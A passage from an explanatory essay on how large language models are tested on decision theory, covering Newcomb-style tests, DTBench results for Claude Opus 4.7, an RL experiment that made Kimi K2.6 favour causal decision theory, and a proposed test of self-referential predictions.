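*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also reports an informal test from early 2026. (A "thirder" holds a certain view about an unrelated probability puzzle.) All seven models tested took one box in Newcomb's problem, and the six that answered a question about the smoking lesion would all smoke. That combination fits FDT, though it also fits EDT with the tickle defence. When the author cut the million to $1,001, only two models switched to taking both boxes. The author suggests that models that switched weren't reasoning from principle, but EDT and FDT both recommend switching unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. The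 test used a handful of prompts, and small changes in wording affected the models' confidence.

Anthropic included DTBench in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Members of the benchmark's team discussed the results in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and explained that only a few questions, such as ones on Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail, separate ordinary EDT from FDT. After setting aside some confounded questions, one of them found 17 on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of those, and ordinary EDT disagrees with both FDT and updateless EDT on only two. A model can therefore score highly for EDT without being likely to pay the predictor who wrote about the termites. The team tentatively plans to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

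Training can also change which decision theory a model endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, from August 2026, trained the model Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. The training compared each answer with others from the same group, so defecting never scored below the group's average and cooperating never scored above it. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say CDT was the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and two moved the other way. The researchers deliberately kept the set-up simple and don't know how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. They also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, 100 times each, and both named FDT every time, though naming a theory is weak evidence of following it.

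None of these evaluations reports how a model responds to a statement about its own choice that it could make false, and there appears to be no published test of that kind. The closest example is in Kimi's reasoning from the start of that training. The prompt told Kimi that the other player was an instance of the same model reading the same sheet. Kimi first treated this as testimony, questioning whether it made their choices match, since random sampling might separate them. It then treated it as a stipulation, accepted the match and cooperated.

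An experimenter could easily test this directly. She could tell a model that it will choose the bonk over the cookie, once as part of the puzzle and once as a remark by another character, and see whether its answer changes. A model that took the bonk might be following EDT or just deferring to the prompt, so she would also have to ask it why. A model that took the cookie both times could be following either CDT or FDT, and she would need a problem like the virus one to tell which.
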